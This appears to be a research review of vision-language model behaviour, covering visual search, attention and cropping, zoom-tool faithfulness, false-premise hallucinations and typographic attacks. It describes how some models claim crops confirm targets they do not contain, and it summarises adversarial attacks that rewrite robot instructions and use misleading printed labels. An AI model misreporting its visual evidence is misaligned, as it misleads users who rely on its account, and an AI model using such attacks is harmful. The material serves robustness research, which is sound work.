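These models are now old, and newer ones do much better. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested several generations of models on detecting a red T. All of them were perfect at feature search. In conjunction search with 32 items, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 90% of the time when it answered immediately and 98% when it could reason first. Each combination of conditions had only 25 trials, enough to show the large differences but not the small ones.

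*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with humans. It tested 1,250 people and three Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B) on nine kinds of search, using 6,300 images. The task was to find a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in three-dimensional scenes, among 4 to 256 items. The models had to answer without reasoning, and the researchers gave each model every image ten times, with slightly different punctuation in the prompt.

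When the target had a unique colour, the models made errors in under 5% of cases at every set size. In the harder conjunction searches, errors rose to between 40% and 50% in large displays, close to guessing. Across the 18 combinations of search type and dimension, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human error rates and 0.91 with human reaction times. This agreement is not very specific to human search, because six of the 18 combinations have a target with a unique colour, which almost any visual system would find easy. The gap between these six and the other 12 accounts for some of the correlation.

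In two of the conjunction searches, the target was a yellow square among 127 other items. In the first, the others were 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares. In the second, they were 42 yellow circles, 43 blue squares and 42 blue circles. Someone who ignores everything blue has 65 items to consider in the first display but only 43 in the second. People found the second search easier, as Guided Search predicts, but it was harder for the models. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues infer that the models don't use colour to narrow down the search, at least when they have to answer in a single step. The models' result is an average over three small models from one company, so it may not hold for larger models or for models that reason.

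### Deciding that nothing is there

In that study, the models differed most from people in how they handled missing targets. When the target was absent, people took longer in all but the easiest searches and made fewer errors. A model that answers immediately can't take longer, and in crowded displays the three models tended to default to one answer.

The models' default answer depended on the display. With 256 items in the simpler conjunction search, they missed the target at most 9% of the time but wrongly reported one in over half of the displays without it. In the hardest three-dimensional search, where some yellow cubes had a textured surface, they almost never reported an absent target but missed up to 79% of the targets that were present. An overall error rate hides this difference, because always answering "present" and always answering "absent" both produce a 50% error rate when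 half the displays contain the target. Anyone relying on such a model to confirm that something is absent from a cluttered image would need both error rates, measured on similar images.

The researchers suggest that this is part of a general reversal of the human pattern. But people also made fewer errors on absent targets than on present ones, so in the hardest search the models showed the same pattern as people, to a different degree. The models were worse at absent targets only in some of the conjunction searches.

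### Reasoning tokens as a measure of effort

Models that reason before answering can use more computation on harder questions, which gives researchers a measure closer to reaction time. Wick counted the tokens these models produced on each trial and fitted slopes in tokens per item instead of milliseconds per item. In feature search, the slope was at most 0.5 for every model. In conjunction search with the target present, it was 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.98 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 used about 140 more tokens for 32 items than for 4. The models had not been told to reason longer about larger displays. Across 16 combinations of search type, set size and target presence, GPT-5.5's average token count had a correlation of 0.73 with human reaction times.

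The difficulty of making out small letters doesn't seem to explain most of the extra tokens. Wick tested this by blurring the same displays by different amounts. GPT-5.5 used no more tokens on slightly blurred letters than on sharp ones, and its token use rose only when the blur was extreme.

Token count is a poor measure of difficulty when a model chooses not to reason. Claude Opus 4.8 decides for itself how much to reason, and it typically used about five tokens in the conjunction search. Its token counts correlated only 0.21 with human reaction times, though it was as accurate as GPT-5.5. Low token use didn't mean that a task was easy for it, either. When Wick showed it displays of vertical bars and asked whether any bar was tilted, it was right on only 51 of the 100 displays without a tilted bar. GPT-5.5 got all of these right but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when it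 was asked whether any bar was vertical in displays of only tilted bars. The harder search thus led to errors in Opus 4.8 and more tokens in GPT-5.5, though the different wording of the two questions may have contributed.

For the same reason, token counts are not comparable between models. When asked to count the Ts among Ls in displays with one to four Ts, GPT-5.5 was right 99.3% of the time and Opus 96.7%, but GPT-5.5 used roughly ten times as many tokens on the most crowded displays. Wick contrasts this accuracy with people's tendency to miss further targets after finding one, but the experiment had no human participants and used at most four targets, a number people can usually recognize without counting.

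Even within a single model, the slopes resemble human ones for some displays but not others. When GPT-5.5 searched for a red T, its slope was steeper with the target present (4.98) than absent (2.94), the opposite of the human pattern. Wick takes this as a sign that the models don't check the whole display before answering "no", or that they use tokens to justify a target they have already found. But when all the letters were black, the slope was steeper with the target absent (12.5) than present (3.8), which matches the human order and is close to the human ratio. Neither result alone is enough to determine how the model searches.

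A person's reaction time includes everything they did before pressing the key, whereas a token count includes only the text the model wrote. Some of that text may have nothing to do with searching. In a different task, for example, most of Qwen's reasoning about the buffet came after it had noted that there was no bottle. A model may also write more about a busier picture, which Wick acknowledges would produce a positive slope without any search.

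Reasoning length is thus a fair way to compare how hard different displays are for one model, provided that the model reliably reasons and that accuracy is also reported. However, it does not directly measure search time, and if it rises with the number of items, that is weaker evidence of item-by-item search than a similar rise in people's response times, which is itself disputed evidence. Wick proposes giving all models the same fixed reasoning budget and comparing token counts with both the time taken and the content of the reasoning. The comparison with content would be the most informative, because it could separate tokens used to look for the target from tokens used to explain the answer.

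## Attention on the right region and a wrong answer

A model can attend to the right street sign and still misread it, so predicting where it will attend is not enough to predict its answer. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues studied such errors in several VLMs in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) and traced many of them to small visual details.

### Small text and large text

One study sorted TextVQA questions by how much of the image the answer's text covers. LLaVA-1.5 answered 39.4% correctly when the text covered less than 0.5% of the image and 50.7% when it covered at least 5%. The researchers then added a second image, an enlarged, tight crop of the text that annotators had marked. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose to 70.0% on the small text and 57.0% on the large text. GPT-4o also improved on the small text, from 65.8% to 75.6%.

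They conclude that small size causes the errors. But cropping also shows the model where the answer is, so the gain doesn't reveal whether the model had failed to read the text or failed to find it. They measure attention to distinguish the two.

### Relative attention

Raw attention maps are a poor guide here because attention sinks are bright whatever the user asks. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the model twice on the same image, once with the user's question *q* and once with a generic request *q′* to describe the image. Each time, they record the attention weight *A* that each patch *p* receives from the position where the answer begins, averaged over a layer's heads. Relative attention is the ratio:

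$$R(p) = \frac{A(p \mid q)}{A(p \mid q')}$$

Suppose a patch of sky is an attention sink and gets a weight of 0.40 under both requests. A shop sign gets 0.06 when the user asks what word is on it and 0.02 under the generic request. On the raw map for the user's question, the sky is almost seven times as bright as the sign. Dividing each region's weight under that question by its weight under the generic request gives the sky a score of 1 and the sign a score of 3.

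The division can also produce misleading scores. A patch whose weight rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 scores 5, although it gets almost no attention in both cases. A large dog in the middle of the picture may score close to 1 even when the question is about the dog, because a generic description also draws attention to it. The method therefore works best for small details.

To measure whether a model attends to the right place, Zhang and colleagues add up the relative attention inside the correct box *B* and divide by the average total for all boxes of the same size:

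$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{p\in B} R(p)}{\text{average over } B' \text{ of } \sum_{p\in B'} R(p)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the correct region received more than its share of attention. In all four open models they tested, the average ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. They infer that the models usually find the text but can't make it out.

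This is reasonable evidence, but a ratio of 1 is easy to exceed because the comparison boxes include blank walls and sky. Every TextVQA question is also about text, so a question about one sign may raise attention on all the text in the picture, including the wrong sign. Comparing the correct text with other text in the same photograph would be a stricter test.

### Cropping the region automatically

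If a model attends to the right place but can't read what is there, enlarging that place should help. Zhang and colleagues do this without any training or annotation. They first compute a map of how important each patch is. One version uses relative attention. Another avoids the second run by weighting attention with gradients, in simplified form:

$$G(p) = A(p)\cdot \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial \log P(y^*)}{\partial A(p)}\right)$$

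Here *y\** is the first token of the answer the model currently favours. The derivative measures how much more likely that token would become if the patch received more attention, so a sink that contributes little to the answer gets a low score. If *y\** is wrong, the map highlights the patches that support the wrong answer. A third version uses the gradient with respect to the pixels instead of attention, but it helped LLaVA-1.5 less.

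Next, they slide windows of several sizes over the map and find the position with the highest total for each size. They choose the size whose total falls most when the window moves slightly, because the total would fall little if the window were far too small or too large for the bright region. They then crop the image to that window, enlarge the crop to the model's usual input size, and add its image tokens after those of the original image, which they keep because some questions need the whole scene.

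| Test | LLaVA-1.5, no crop | Relative attention | Gradient-weighted | InstructBLIP, no crop | Relative attention | Gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 47.8 | 55.2 | 56.1 | 33.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| V* (small details in large photographs) | 42.4 | 62.3 | 57.1 | 35.6 | 42.4 | 37.7 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
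| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 16.0 | 19.6 | 19.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| GQA (general questions) | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 75.6 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 76.1 |

The largest gain, on V*, needed an extra step because shrinking the benchmark's large photographs to the model's input size can erase the target. Zhang and colleagues cut each photograph into blocks, computed a map for each block and joined the maps. Without this step, relative attention raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy only to 47.6%, so about three quarters of the gain came from giving the model a sharper image during the search.

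On TextVQA, the annotators' crops raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to about 64%, averaged over all text sizes. The automatic crops achieved a little under half of that gain. They helped least with counting and with relations between objects, because the method picks only one region. Zhang and colleagues say that InstructBLIP gains less than LLaVA-1.5 because its developers never trained its language model to use image tokens. InstructBLIP did gain less on V* and DocVQA, but it gained more on TextVQA.

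### Models that request their own crops

Newer VLMs can zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a survey of this approach, lists cropping and zooming among the tools for finding details that a model might miss in a single view. The model writes the coordinates of a box, a program cuts that region out of the full-resolution image, and the crop enters the model's context as new image tokens. The model can then answer or zoom again. Developers usually train this behaviour with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer.

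A crop shown beside an answer looks like evidence for it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three open models use the crops they request. The researchers interrupted each model after its first zoom request on V* questions and returned either a crop centred on the target or a random crop without it. A language model then judged whether the next stretch of reasoning described the target as visible.

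| Model | Correct crop, but the model denies the target (%) | Wrong crop, but the model reports the target (%) | Crops judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |

DeepEyes and PixelReasoner also reported the target in at least 95% of plain grey or black images. CodeV made the opposite error, although its developers had rewarded it for zooming into the correct region. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judge on 95.6% of a sample of replaced crops, so judging errors don't explain these results.

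DeepEyes stated or implied an answer before it received the crop on 88% of questions, and it kept that answer in 95% of those cases. PixelReasoner answered early on only 22% of questions and CodeV on 8%, so their errors must have another cause. The three models seldom needed the crop, since removing the zoom tool changed their accuracy by at most about three points on V* and on HR-Bench, another test with large photographs.

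Attention explains only some of this. Averaged over all layers and heads, DeepEyes gave the first crop 0.7% of its attention while writing its response to it, which is consistent with ignoring the crop. But PixelReasoner gave the crop 6.0% and still reported targets in blank images. A model can evidently attend to a crop and then describe something that isn't in it.

### How much the crops contribute

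Zhao and colleagues cite two earlier audits that measured how crops affect the final answer. One of them, *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), replaced every crop with a random one from the same image. DeepEyes's accuracy on V* hardly changed (83.3% to 83.8%), but Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 91.1% to 30.4%. These two models often wrote in their reasoning that the crop didn't match the request, and they kept zooming, frequently until they reached the zoom limit. Some of the drop therefore comes from runs that never produced an answer. Accuracy stayed well below normal even when the team forced an answer at the limit, so these two models seem to depend on what their crops contain.

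The same audit measured the effect of single crops. Wang and colleagues had the model choose an option partway through its reasoning and computed its lead *g*, the probability of the correct option minus that of the likeliest wrong one. They did this once with the real crop and once with a random crop in its place:

$$\text{visual evidence gain} = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{random}}$$

In DeepEyes, a real crop raised the lead by 0.41 on average, but a random crop raised it by 0.36, so only 0.05 came from what the crop showed and the rest came from the act of zooming. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop raised the lead by 0.20 and a random one by almost nothing. But in Qwen3-VL-8B's runs that ended with a wrong answer, real crops left the lead 0.20 lower on average than random ones did.

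Wang and colleagues then counted the runs that used crops well. A run qualified if the model wasn't already nearly certain of the correct option, at least one crop had a positive visual evidence gain, and the model stopped zooming once it was nearly certain. On V*, 7.9% of DeepEyes's runs qualified, 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 45.0% of Mini-o3's. These runs accounted for most of the accuracy gain from zooming. This is partly by definition, because a run qualifies only if a crop moved the model towards the correct option. Many of the runs that didn't qualify were ones in which the model was already nearly certain of the correct option, so zooming wasted computation but didn't necessarily mislead anyone. The single-crop test requires the model's internal probabilities, so the team couldn't run it on closed models.

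The other audit, *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of the improvement from training a model to zoom depends on zooming. The researchers trained two Qwen models and tested saved versions with and without the zoom tool. By their measure, 70% of the change in accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 78% in Qwen3-VL-8B appeared without the tool. Training without the tool gave almost the same tool-free accuracy as training with it. However, zooming already helped Qwen3-VL-8B before this training, when it scored 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without it.

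Ma and colleagues also examined 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got wrong after training, despite zooming in. In 52 cases, the crop was in the wrong place. In 37, the crop showed enough for a person to answer. In the other 10, the crop was in the right place but the detail was still too small or unclear. Better localization alone would therefore leave many of these cases unsolved.

### Training models to read their crops

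Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see how it came to ignore crops. During training, its accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, and the share of wrong crops in which it reported the target rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that the training questions caused this. If a model can answer from the whole image, it gets the same reward whether or not it reads the crop.

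For their own model, FaithTwI, they repeatedly chose questions that its current version answered better with the correct crop than without it. FaithTwI judged 94.5% of the replaced crops correctly. Zooming also raised its score on the larger HR-Bench images from 71.5% to 77.3%.

The ablations suggest that the accurate descriptions come more from the 1,000 worked examples the model studied before reinforcement learning than from this selection of questions. Without the examples, the model judged only 51.9% of crops correctly. Without the selection and a reward that accompanies it, the model still judged 91.9% correctly. The reasoning in the examples states whether the target is visible in each crop, which is what the test measures. The selection and its reward mattered more for answers, adding about five points on the larger HR-Bench images.

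*ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edits one small object in very large photographs to make sets of up to three versions with different answers. In one set, a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. A model that always assumes a smartphone gets one version right but fails the set, and a model that never reads the edited area has at best a 1 in 27 chance of getting all three right. In training, a correct answer earns more reward when the model also tends to answer the other versions correctly. This raised the share of sets solved to 63.3%, compared with 59.3% for standard reinforcement learning on the same data. The 9-billion-parameter model zoomed in on the object no more often than a model trained on each version separately, but it read the object correctly more often.

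### Returning to the image while reasoning

A model can also return to the original image tokens partway through its reasoning, without requesting a crop. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, measured this with *c*, the share of attention that each new text token gives to the image, averaged over the heads in the middle layers. They compared it with the average for the previous 16 tokens:

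$$z_t = \frac{\max(0,\ c_t - \bar{c}_t)}{\bar{c}_t}$$

If attention to the image averaged 0.10 over the previous tokens and is 0.15 at the next, the score is 0.5. A high score means that attention returns to the image after a stretch of reasoning in text. In three VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these peaks kept recurring during correct reasoning but more often disappeared or came at the wrong time during wrong reasoning.

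Blocking attention to the image at the peaks lowered accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of whether answers follow the image, by 4.8 points on average. Blocking it at random other positions lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Peaks have more attention on the image by definition, so blocking them also removes more visual information, which may explain part of the difference. The team also added artificial peaks to failed runs at the points where the model was expected to return to the image. This raised accuracy by 2.9 points, whereas adding them at random points lowered it by 0.6 points. The timing seems to matter, but most of the failed runs still failed.

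RECAP is a training method that uses the peaks to decide which reasoning steps get credit for a correct final answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.6% on HallusionBench after this training and 62.8% after standard reinforcement learning. The other two models gained about as much. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions, the gain was only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

### Predicting the answer from a map or a crop

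An attention map can help predict an error when the model attends to the wrong place. In the letter strips, for example, the gaze heads revealed skipped panels but not misread letters. Relative attention has the same limitation because it is about equally strong on the correct text whether or not the model reads it correctly. The size of the bright region may be more informative. If the region covers a tiny part of the photograph, the user has reason to doubt the answer and supply a closer picture.

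A displayed crop shows which region the model requested, but that region may not contain the target. Human annotators found the target in 66% of DeepEyes's first crops, 52% of PixelReasoner's, 68% of CodeV's and 91% of FaithTwI's. When the crop missed the target, DeepEyes and PixelReasoner continued as if the crop contained it at least 85% of the time. The answer may still be right, because the model also has the whole image, but the crop doesn't support it.

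Even when the crop contains the target, the user still has to check the answer against it. In the photograph with the TV remote, DeepEyes zoomed in on the whole remote and then wrote that the crop confirmed the object was a smartphone. When Lin and colleagues gave it only that crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". Users can try the same check when the question doesn't depend on the rest of the scene. A different answer is a good reason to distrust the first.

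## Questions that assume something false

A question can assume something false, unlike in the cropping experiments, where the question was sound and the model misread the picture. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe, for example, the four waterlilies in a picture of three. The researchers call it a prompt-induced hallucination when a model goes along with the false number.

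### Four waterlilies instead of three

Researchers tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about 7 billion parameters, on pictures of two to nine objects. They first asked each model how many objects there were and kept only the pictures it counted correctly. Then they asked it to describe the objects, but overstated the number by one to five.

With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They repeated the prompt's false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, the rate approached 80% to 90%, and the size of the error hardly mattered. The models also went beyond repeating the false number and invented details to fit it. When the prompt mentioned 52 wine glasses, Qwen2-VL described two glasses as a grid of 13 rows and 4 columns.

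Rudman and colleagues attribute the rise to the models' falling confidence. When asked the neutral counting question, the models gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects. From five objects onwards, they gave more probability to neighbouring numbers, although the true number was still the most likely answer.

Suppose that mentioning a number in the prompt multiplies its probability relative to the others by 7. If the model would otherwise give "three" a probability of 0.95 and "four" 0.03, then "three" is still the most likely answer when the prompt mentions "four". If it would give "seven" 0.5 and "eight" 0.3, mentioning "eight" makes "eight" the most likely answer.

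Confidence is probably only part of the explanation. The correlation between these probabilities and following the prompt was 0.46 in Janus-Pro, 0.37 in Qwen2-VL and only 0.10 in LLaVA-OneVision. Confidence also doesn't explain the most extreme errors. A model shown nine cats should give "59" almost no probability, yet models readily described 59 cats when the prompt gave that number.

### The heads that copy the number

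To find the attention heads responsible, the team replaced a head's output *H* at every token with its average over all *T* tokens:

$$\tilde H_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T} H_u$$

This keeps the head's average contribution but removes whatever differs from token to token, such as the identity of a number. They did this to one head at a time and counted how often the model switched from the false number to the true one. Changing the most effective head in each model caused the switch in 49% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision, 39% in Qwen2-VL and 31% in Janus-Pro.

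They then switched off several of the best heads together, choosing the group size that worked best for each model. This was ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro but three in Qwen2-VL, where switching off ten cut the success rate from 67% to 3%. The table gives percentages of answers to the false prompts, and the remaining answers contained some other number or none.

| Answer | Heads switched off | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
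|---|---|---|---|---|
| False number | none | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| False number | random, same layers | 37.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| False number | selected | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| True number | none | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| True number | random, same layers | 48.5 | 39.0 | 34.0 |
| True number | selected | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

The models could still count. Accuracy on the neutral question changed by about a point in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro and rose by four points in LLaVA-OneVision.

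Turning off the same heads, without a new search, also reduced errors about colour. When the prompt gave an object the wrong colour, LLaVA-OneVision repeated it in 99% of cases with the heads on and 5% with them off. The rate fell from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because 10% to 16% of the answers with the heads off avoided the error by not mentioning a colour.

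Many of the heads are in the language model's first layer, including seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five in Qwen2-VL. These two models have different image encoders but share a language model, and half of their top ten heads are in the same positions. The tendency to copy the prompt therefore seems to come mainly from the language model and to start before much of the picture's content has reached the text tokens.

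### Whether the heads do the same work in each model

The top head attends almost entirely to nearby text in LLaVA-OneVision, almost entirely to the image in Janus-Pro, and to both in Qwen2-VL. An attention map would not have identified any of these heads as the source of the false number.

With the selected attention heads turned off, all three models repeated the prompt less and attended more to the image. At the layer where attention changed most, the image's share of attention rose by 12 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision, 5 in Qwen2-VL and 4 in Janus-Pro.

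Rudman and colleagues also separated copying the prompt's content from copying its wording. If the prompt mentions a purple banana and the banana is yellow, "the banana is purple" copies the content, while "the yellow banana" copies the wording. With the heads off, LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro copied the wording of the colour prompts less often, but Qwen2-VL copied it more often (54% of answers, up from 40%). The team concludes that the heads work differently in each model. But the evidence on Qwen2-VL is mixed, because in the counting test, the share of its answers that wrote the number as a digit, as the prompt did, fell from 28% to 5% when the heads were turned off.

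### How the instruction settles a conflict

The waterlily prompt doesn't specify whether to trust the text or the picture. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B a picture and a passage of text that supported different answers, and told each model which to follow.

They then blocked attention between groups of tokens, three layers at a time. The model became much less likely to follow the instruction when the instruction's tokens couldn't attend to the picture or the passage, but blocking the answer's tokens from attending to them made little difference. The drop came from the words that named the source to follow. Words that only set the format, such as a request for a one-word answer, had little effect, even when the team swapped the order of the two kinds of words.

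The instruction tokens therefore gather content from both sources before the answer begins. This fits the letter-strip experiments, in which tokens between the shape's name and the answer already held the letter.

To trace the decision, they converted the instruction tokens' vectors at each layer into scores for vocabulary entries and computed a margin:

$$\Delta S = S_{\text{requested}} - S_{\text{competing}}$$

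Each *S* is the highest score among the words for that source's answer. In early layers, the requested source led in about half of the examples, as chance would predict. In later layers, it led in over 95% of the examples that the model answered as instructed. When the model did not follow the instruction, the competing source took the lead in the later layers. Even then, the attention steps pushed towards the requested source, while the feed-forward steps had no consistent effect.

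Following the text depends mostly on a few attention heads. On examples where Qwen2.5-VL-7B had correctly followed the text, zeroing 40 heads at the instruction tokens, about 5% of the total, cut its success by around 60 points. Zeroing random heads had little effect. Amplifying the output of 30 selected heads fixed up to about 60% of the failures, although too much amplification broke the model. Zhang and colleagues say the heads are specific to this task because zeroing them barely changed general test scores, but they zeroed at most 30 heads in those tests.

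In another experiment, the model captioned pictures that came with misleading text. Blocking the instruction's tokens from attending to the picture cut a standard caption score from 18.6 to 0.8, while blocking the caption's own tokens from doing so left it at 18.4. This shows that the picture's content reaches the caption through the instruction. It is weaker evidence about how the model chooses between the picture and the text, because blocking that route leaves the model with almost no information from the picture.

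In the waterlily prompt, the false number is among the tokens that gather the picture's content, which may make it harder for the model to reject. However, the copying heads are mostly in early layers and the heads that resolve the conflict are in later ones, and neither study tested how the two groups interact.

### Objects that resemble the one in the question

Models also accept false premises about which objects are present, not just about numbers and colours. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on absent objects that resembled something in the picture, such as a magazine when the picture showed a newspaper. When asked whether the object was there, the models were right 78% of the time on average. When the question assumed it was there, such as by asking whether the magazine was in the upper or lower half, they rejected the premise only 44% of the time. They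 rejected it 73% of the time when the absent objects were chosen without regard to resemblance.

In the five models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning lowered the average rejection rate for look-alikes from 61% to 40%. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that there was no licence plate, then wrote about which sign the user might have meant and gave that sign's position as the plate's. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors involved objects that they correctly reported as absent when asked directly.

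Attention is a poor warning sign that a false assumption has misled a model. In 50 pairs of responses, attention to the real object per answer token was 17% higher when the question assumed the look-alike was there than when it asked whether the look-alike was there. But a model also has to attend to the newspaper to tell that it isn't a magazine. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that a false claim instead lowered attention to the video, by about 2 percentage points before instruction tuning and 5 after, though this result is only a correlation.

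### Rewritten instructions to a robot

Someone other than the user can also change the request. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. All the tests ran in simulation. Four of the text attacks use white-box access to choose damaging changes of a particular kind.

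Replacing a named object with a vague phrase did the most harm of the four changes, and the robot failed in 74% of trials. When "the black bowl" became "the one", the arm moved towards the right drawer but grasped the wrong object or moved unsteadily. Yan and colleagues conclude that the model needs the object's name to connect the instruction with the right part of the image. This is plausible, because a query computed from "one" contains little that would match a bowl's key better than a plate's. The robot failed in 56% of trials when the attack changed or removed an attribute such as colour, in about half when it added a negation or comparison, and in about 40% when it made a description of place or quantity less precise.

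These rates are hard to interpret because the results don't list them alongside the failure rate for the original instructions. The robot failed in 82% of trials when random code was added after the instruction, even though the object's name was intact, so unfamiliar text alone may cause many of the failures. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also describes a robot model that made nearly the same movements when the instruction was gibberish, and grasped at empty air when the object was missing. That model was apparently repeating a memorized movement rather than using the object's name.

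*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight robot models on instructions with false or impossible premises. Even when the robots failed, they often kept approaching the original object, with early movements much like those of a successful run. A failed task therefore doesn't show that the robot has lost its target.

### Mistakes, leading questions and altered text

A user can be honestly mistaken. *VLN-NF* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the plate on the kitchen table when the plate is in the lounge. It also cites a study in which people misremembered an object's location about one time in seven. A helpful model would point out the error and, if the intended object is clear, continue with the task.

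A leading question suggests its own answer by taking something for granted. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed in 1975 that such questions can make people later report seeing an object that was never there. When a question assumes something false, the model should reject the assumption before it answers anything else.

If an attacker alters the text of a user's request, the model never receives the original, which may have been accurate. Correcting the false detail isn't enough, because the user may have wanted something else entirely.

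The model can't tell these cases apart from the words alone. "Describe the four waterlilies" produces the same tokens whether the user miscounted, wanted to test the model or originally wrote "three". Comparing the text with the picture can expose the false number but not its origin. It also can't detect a change that fits the picture, such as "left drawer" to "right drawer" when both exist. Preventing that requires protecting the text on its way from the user to the model. (Misleading words inside the picture are a separate problem, because they arrive as image tokens.)

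A vague phrase isn't false. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should decline to act, treats "the wooden block" as ambiguous rather than as a false premise when the scene has several blocks. A robot could sensibly ask which one the user means, but VLA-Fool's measure would count that as a failure.

### Using a description while checking it

A model has to use the user's description to find the target and still reject any part of it that the picture contradicts. Given "the four waterlilies", the model should use the noun to guide its attention and check the number against the picture. But if the picture showed one group of three waterlilies and another of four, the model would need the number to identify the target, so no fixed rule about which words to trust works for every picture.

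Always trusting the picture over the user would also cause errors, because models misread pictures. The three models in the waterlily study counted seven objects correctly only 48% to 56% of the time, so a user who says there are seven may well be a better source than the model's own count. The tests with false numbers left out pictures that the model had miscounted, so they don't show how often switching off the copying heads would make a model wrongly correct an accurate user. There is some sign that switching off the heads does harm when the prompt gives the true number. In LLaVA-OneVision, which rarely writes digits, it lowered the probability of the word for that number by 18%.

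The right response isn't always clear. Someone who asks about a magazine when the image shows a newspaper instead probably means the newspaper. Seed-2.0-Lite often said the named object wasn't there and then gave the position of a visible substitute, which is arguably the best reply to an honest mistake. One automatic judge accepted 69% of its answers to the look-alike questions, and a stricter one accepted 54%.

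Telling a model to be careful has had mixed results. Hou and colleagues added an instruction to check the premises and stop if they were false. The instruction didn't consistently make robots abandon impossible tasks, and some models did worse on valid ones. In *VLN-NF*, letting a navigation agent report that an object was missing could make it give up too early.

Training on examples of false premises looks more promising. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang et al., 2025) sorts such questions into 13 types and reports that training on them clearly improved models' ability to recognize false premises. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh et al., 2026) reports that training models to prefer answers that fit the picture over answers that go along with the question reduced errors of this kind, with no loss on general visual tests.

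Another option is to ask a neutral question first, such as how many waterlilies there are or whether there is a magazine. The models in the waterlily study had answered the counting question correctly for every picture used in the false-number test. But the extra question takes more computation, and the ten models in the look-alike test would still have accepted about 22% of the absent objects.

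## Written words in the image that compete with the user's request

Words in an image can mislead a model even when the user's question is sound. In a typographic attack, someone places misleading words in an image so that the model follows them instead of what the image shows. Unlike a computed perturbation, the attack requires no calculation or access to the model, and can be made with a pen and a sticky note.

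### Labels that override the object

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) showed that a misleading label could override the pictured object in CLIP. In the usual example, CLIP classifies an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod. CLIP, like SigLIP, is trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, so a program can classify a picture by choosing the category name whose vector is closest to the picture's. Captions on the web probably often repeat words visible in the picture, so this training rewards an encoder that can read.

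*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) traces how a written word in an image affects CLIP's classification. Besides the image patches, CLIP's image encoder has one extra token that gathers information from them. CLIP compares this token's final vector with the category names, so a word affects the classification only if its content reaches that token.

The team printed a wrong category name on each picture in a set drawn from 100 ImageNet categories. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the summary token, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy on the word stayed low at first, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and passed 99% by the last layer in every model. Attention steps raised both accuracies and feed-forward steps tended to lower them, so the team looked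 for attention heads that add information about the word to the summary token.

### Finding the heads

To find them, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{j\in \text{text}} a_h(x,j)}{\sum_{j\in \text{patches}} a_h(x,j)}$$

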